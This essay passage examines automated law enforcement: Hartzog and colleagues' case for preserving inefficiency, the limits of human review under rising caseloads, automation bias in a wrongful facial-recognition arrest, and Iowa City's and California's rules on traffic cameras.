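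Checking for shared errors requires evidence from outside the text. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) used 10,901 yearly statements in which Korean listed companies disclosed whether they counted as small or medium enterprises. Bae's hand-written version of the law matched 83–86% of them. Adding one transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to 89–90%. A careful human reading of the law therefore differed from the companies' statements in about one case in ten, though the companies may have been wrong in some of those cases.

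Four language models then wrote their own versions of the rules from different selections of the legal texts. For three of the models, Bae's method of choosing texts appeared to help more when the rules were graded against Bae's own reading than when they were graded against the companies' records. Bae cautions that part of this difference comes from how the comparison was built. It is still a reason to be wary of high scores based on agreement with a human version, since the model and the human may have misread the law in the same way.

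Legal training does not remove the disagreement either. Bae cites a 2021 study by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained people turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. Their versions differed unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms, which supports the 2013 advice to settle a specification before programming.

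## The case for keeping law enforcement inefficient

Even when a detailed specification settles what counts as speeding, the state must still decide how much speeding to punish. Shay, Conti and colleagues addressed that question in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement* (2012). Hartzog and colleagues gave the group's answer in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, arguing that governments should deliberately keep some of the cost and uncertainty of human enforcement. In the version of *A Conservation Theory of Governance for Automated Law Enforcement* they presented in 2014, Conti, Hartzog and colleagues called these inefficiencies "natural safeguards against abuse".

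### How automating one stage leads to the next

The group's model has three parties: the person under observation, the agencies that enforce the law, and the courts. The first of its three stages, surveillance, ends when a possible offence is detected. Analysis covers identifying a suspect, holding any trial, deciding guilt and setting the sentence. Action means carrying out the sentence, whether a posted ticket or a prison term. Hartzog described the stages in 2013 as a feedback loop, because warnings and notices go back to the person observed.

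With a red-light camera, photographing the car is surveillance, deciding that its owner is liable is analysis, and mailing the ticket is action. A city can automate any one of these stages and leave the others to people.

Automating surveillance creates more work for the people who analyse the results. Suppose officers at a junction used to report 10 drivers a day, and a new camera reports 200. Staff who had time to examine 10 cases carefully can't do that for 200, so the city has to hire more people, ignore most of the cases or buy software to judge them. If it buys the software, it may have nearly 200 confirmed offences a day and a reason to automate the tickets too. Hartzog and colleagues expected officials to want automated tickets, partly to avoid ignoring offences they knew about and partly for the money. Philadelphia earned $17 million from red-light camera fines in 2013.

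### Laws written for costly enforcement

Hartzog and colleagues think legislators probably expected enforcement to take time, labour and money, so that police would concentrate on serious offences and let many minor ones go. Automation greatly reduces all three. One of their examples is the K5, a security robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated $6.25 an hour, a dollar less than the federal minimum wage. When enforcement costs almost nothing, far more conduct is punished under the same law, although no legislature has voted for the change. In the group's 2013 experiment, a typical driver could have received over 500 tickets in an hour on a commuting route that had at most two police cars on a given day.

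The weakest part of this argument is the claim about what legislators expected, which Hartzog and colleagues infer from how enforcement used to work. The claim probably holds better for some laws than for others. Legislators who set a speed limit may expect drivers to exceed it slightly, but those who ban drunk driving presumably want the police to catch every offender.

A legislature could also respond to automated enforcement by raising the speed limit or lowering the fine, without making the machines less efficient. Hartzog and colleagues prefer to keep some inefficiency because they do not want to set "principles of forgiveness in stone". Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate unusual cases, and automated systems are hard to modify once a city depends on them.

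### Objections to perfect enforcement

The group opposes perfect enforcement even by machines that make no mistakes. One reason is that the law often excuses people who commit an offence to prevent a greater harm. The 2012 paper gave the examples of a driver rushing someone to hospital and a person under a restraining order whose only way home crosses a bridge inside the forbidden area. A sensor records where they were or how fast they went, but not why. This is a good argument against automatic punishment but a weaker one against detecting every offence, since a court could still hear the driver's reasons afterwards.

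Hartzog and colleagues also argue that societies sometimes need people to break unjust laws, and mention Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. But Gandhi and King broke laws openly, and their imprisonment drew attention to their causes. Perfect enforcement would be a greater threat to people who have to disobey in secret, such as those who hid fugitives from slavery.

Their third reason is that people should be able to choose to obey. If a system makes offences impossible, they write, its subjects are imprisoned rather than law-abiding. This applies much more to prevention than to punishment, since a driver who is certain to be fined can still decide to speed. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2025), in *Automated law enforcement*, gives the example of a car that operates only if the driver is fit and sober. Hartzog called perfect prevention even more problematic than perfect enforcement at We Robot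 in 2013, according to Robohub. Yet few people would defend a drunk driver's freedom to choose, because the choice could kill other people.

At the same session, Conti suggested that perfect enforcement would drive out people who take some risk for gain, even though society might want to keep that behaviour. Robohub paraphrased the remark and reported no example. His point is plausible for someone starting a business where the law is unclear, but less so for a speeding driver, who puts others at risk.

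### The conservation principle

Under the group's conservation principle, anyone who automates one stage of enforcement should preserve or increase inefficiency and indeterminacy at another. Inefficiency limits how many cases the state can pursue, which forces it to set priorities. Indeterminacy lets a person reach a different result in an unusual case. Hartzog and colleagues compare this to literary interpretation, in which readers fill the gaps in a text from their own experience. Similarly, a person who knows about icy roads can fill some of the gaps in a sensor's record.

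In 2015, Conti and his co-authors assumed that software always gives the same output for the same input, and that "for the time being" it could make few distinctions between cases. A language model can now read and weigh a driver's explanation. A city could therefore have some indeterminacy in enforcement at almost no cost, and would need a separate reason to keep enforcement slow or expensive.

The main way to apply the principle is human review. If a camera does the surveillance, a person checks what it flags. If software decides guilt, a person reviews the decision, and if the system also issues the penalty, a person hears appeals. Technoccult (2014) quotes Hartzog as saying that less efficient enforcement can just mean putting humans back in the loop.

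Governments can also use what the group calls governors, legal or technical limits that hold a system below its full capacity. For instance, police could monitor far more telephone calls than they do, but they need legal authorisation for a wiretap.

Finally, governments can tolerate some countermeasures that people use to frustrate surveillance, such as wearing masks, using pseudonyms or encrypting messages. Hartzog and colleagues would explicitly permit some of these. They contrast this with American copyright law, which bans circumventing copy protection. But countermeasures protect anyone with the skill and motive to use them, and a mask hides a bank robber as well as a protester. Human review is fairer because a reviewer can consider what the person did.

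Hartzog and colleagues want governments to preserve inefficiency "proportionally", but they give no unit for measuring it. If a camera detects 20 times as many offences as an officer did, nobody can calculate whether two reviewers, a cap on the number of cameras or an easier appeal would restore the balance. They acknowledge that the right place for inefficiency depends on context and that their theory needs refinement for specific cases. As it stands, the theory can prompt a city to decide who will review cases before it buys the cameras, but it doesn't help the city work out how many reviewers to hire.

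### What happens to human review as cases increase

Hartzog and colleagues give an example of human review from Modesto, California, where a police officer, Steve Silva, personally approved each ticket from red-light cameras supplied by Redflex. He usually had about 40 cases a day and rejected about 20 percent. He rejected cases if he could not identify the driver, if a large vehicle hid the line, or if the car was very close to the line. Most of these reasons were doubts about the evidence, so his review mainly prevented errors and only occasionally involved leniency.

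The work took Silva a few hours a day, and if that means three, he spent four and a half minutes on each case. Reviewing 400 cases a day with the same care would take 30 hours and lead to about 80 rejections, so the city would need four officers. A single officer working eight hours without a break would have 72 seconds per case. If the rejection rate then fell to 5 percent, 60 more drivers a day would receive tickets that Silva would have rejected, though the city could still truthfully say that an officer had approved every ticket.

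In 2014, Conti distinguished between automated weapons with a human in the loop and those that a human only monitors, but did not say which arrangement he preferred. The distinction also fits traffic cameras. An officer who has 72 seconds for each case is formally in the loop, because no ticket goes out without approval, but in practice may do little more than monitor the system.

More time would not solve automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's answer even when they have reason to doubt it. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes how officers arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Facial recognition software, which searches billions of photographs from the internet, had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the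 fraud, and had never been to North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December.

The software's manufacturer said trained professionals had to corroborate its results independently. Vagle argues that automation bias leads police to skip such work, but says it is unclear how much checking took place before the warrant. The case therefore cannot show whether officers trusted the software too much or were simply careless, but it does show that a wrong match can survive several human decisions. A reviewer needs evidence from outside the system, such as where the suspect was that day, and a reason to look for it.

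The Lipps case also shows that inefficiency can hurt the accused. A slower investigation might have cleared her before the arrest, but slow procedure afterwards kept her in jail. Hartzog and colleagues recognise a milder form of this problem, in which an automated government wears people down, as telephone menus do, by making them use their own time to contest its decisions. The principle should therefore also require that inefficiency burden the enforcer more than the accused.

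### Iowa City's ordinance

In June 2013, Iowa City's council voted 7–0 to ban traffic cameras, drones and most uses of number-plate readers, unless an officer or parking attendant was at the scene, witnessed the offence and personally issued the ticket. This put nearly all of the work back on the enforcer. Hartzog said the requirement went beyond having an official review cases at a remote terminal, according to IAPP's *Iowa City proposes 3 in 1 anti surveillance bill*. Hartzog and colleagues later cited the ordinance as an example of their theory. But a camera saves little labour if an officer has to stand beside it, so the rule works more like a ban than a way of moving inefficiency to another stage.

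Hennigan (2013) reported in *Iowa City passes what may be unique traffic surveillance law* that the council was responding to a petition and that most of its members still supported red-light cameras. The city had no plans for drones and wanted plate readers only for parking. Hunter (2024) reported in *IC City Council approves use of license plate readers in parking ramps* that the council voted 4–3 in August 2024 to allow plate readers in city parking ramps and on some parking enforcement vehicles. That amendment concerned parking, so the ban on traffic cameras appears to have survived it.

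### Discretion and racial bias

Keeping human discretion also keeps its abuses. Law professor Elizabeth Joh argued in 2007 that police often use minor traffic offences as a pretext to stop drivers they want to investigate for something else, and that racial stereotypes influence whom they stop. Widespread automated enforcement could end these stops. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh wrote that police might object to losing the pretext, and that the public might object to mass enforcement.

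Hartzog and colleagues concede that police discretion has "acknowledged problems", and tell anyone applying their theory to consider the advantages of eliminating it in some areas, but they do not say which. The roadside stop is a strong candidate, because the officer can see the driver and may search the car. Someone reviewing a photograph of a number plate has much less opportunity to discriminate. Silva's review in Modesto fell between the two, because he had to compare the driver's face with official records.

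### California's speed cameras

California's current pilot programme automates the roadside stop but keeps people in the later stages. In *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), the California Legislature found that racial bias in traffic stops puts drivers of color at risk, and authorised six cities to use speed cameras. The cameras may photograph only the rear of a car, and photographs in the notice must leave out the rear window. Bias could still affect which streets get cameras, so the law requires cities to put them in socioeconomically diverse places.

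The law does not penalize anyone driving less than 11 mph over the limit. A vehicle's first violation in a city at 11 to 15 mph over brings only a warning, and after that the penalty is $50. Higher speeds carry larger penalties, up to $500 at 100 mph or above. None of these penalties puts points on a licence. This leniency is the same for everyone and needs no discretion.

A city employee must issue each notice, the city makes the final decision, and it cannot pay the camera supplier per notice. In San Francisco, the vendor checks each citation before city staff do, according to ABC7 News' *How much revenue was made after 16K citations in 1 month*.

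An owner who contests a notice first gets a free review, which can cancel the notice because of extenuating circumstances. The owner can then have a hearing before an independent examiner, but normally has to pay the penalty first. An appeal to a court costs $25, which is refunded if the owner wins. These rules put much of the cost on the city, but some people with a good excuse will probably pay $50 to save time.

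Oakland's speed camera programme illustrates how much work human review can take on a large scale. According to the City of Oakland's *Oakland Speed Safety Cameras* (2026), the city's 35 cameras led to about 2,800 warnings and citations a day in the month to mid-July 2026. At Silva's estimated pace, checking them would take 210 hours a day, or about 26 people working eight-hour shifts. Oakland's checks should be quicker, though, because nobody has to identify the driver.

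From mid-May to mid-June, the vendor, Verra Mobility, had too few trained staff to process violations before the legal deadline, and the city issued far fewer notices. The need for human labour had limited enforcement, much as Hartzog and colleagues say it should. But it did so arbitrarily, because the drivers who escaped notices were no more deserving than those who received them. Verra responded by adding staff.

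Across Oakland's 18 camera locations, the number of vehicles going at least 11 mph over the limit fell by an average of 70 percent between 2024 and 2026. In San Francisco, dangerous speeding at camera locations fell by 84 percent over the first 18 months, according to Tingson (2026), in *San Francisco speed cameras reduce dangerous speeding by 84%, city says*. These reductions are large, although they were measured only at the camera sites, and speeds in Oakland began to fall after the city announced the locations but before it installed the cameras. Oakland estimates that a pedestrian has a 2 in 10 chance of surviving a collision with a car going 40 mph and a 9 in 10 chance at 20 mph. Inefficiency that let more drivers speed would therefore lead to more deaths, and Hartzog and colleagues give little weight to this harm. But both cities achieved their reductions with a generous tolerance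 for speeding, so they did not need perfect enforcement.

Better technology can increase enforcement even when the law stays the same. SFMTA's *One Year in, Speeding is Down by 79%* (2026) attributes a recent rise in San Francisco's citations partly to improved cameras that catch a greater share of speeding drivers. Reviewers therefore get more cases even as speeding declines. California requires each city to report how many contested notices it dismisses at each level of review, but not how many cases its employees reject before issuing a notice. Without a figure comparable to Silva's 20 percent, the public cannot tell whether those employees are judging the cases or merely approving them.
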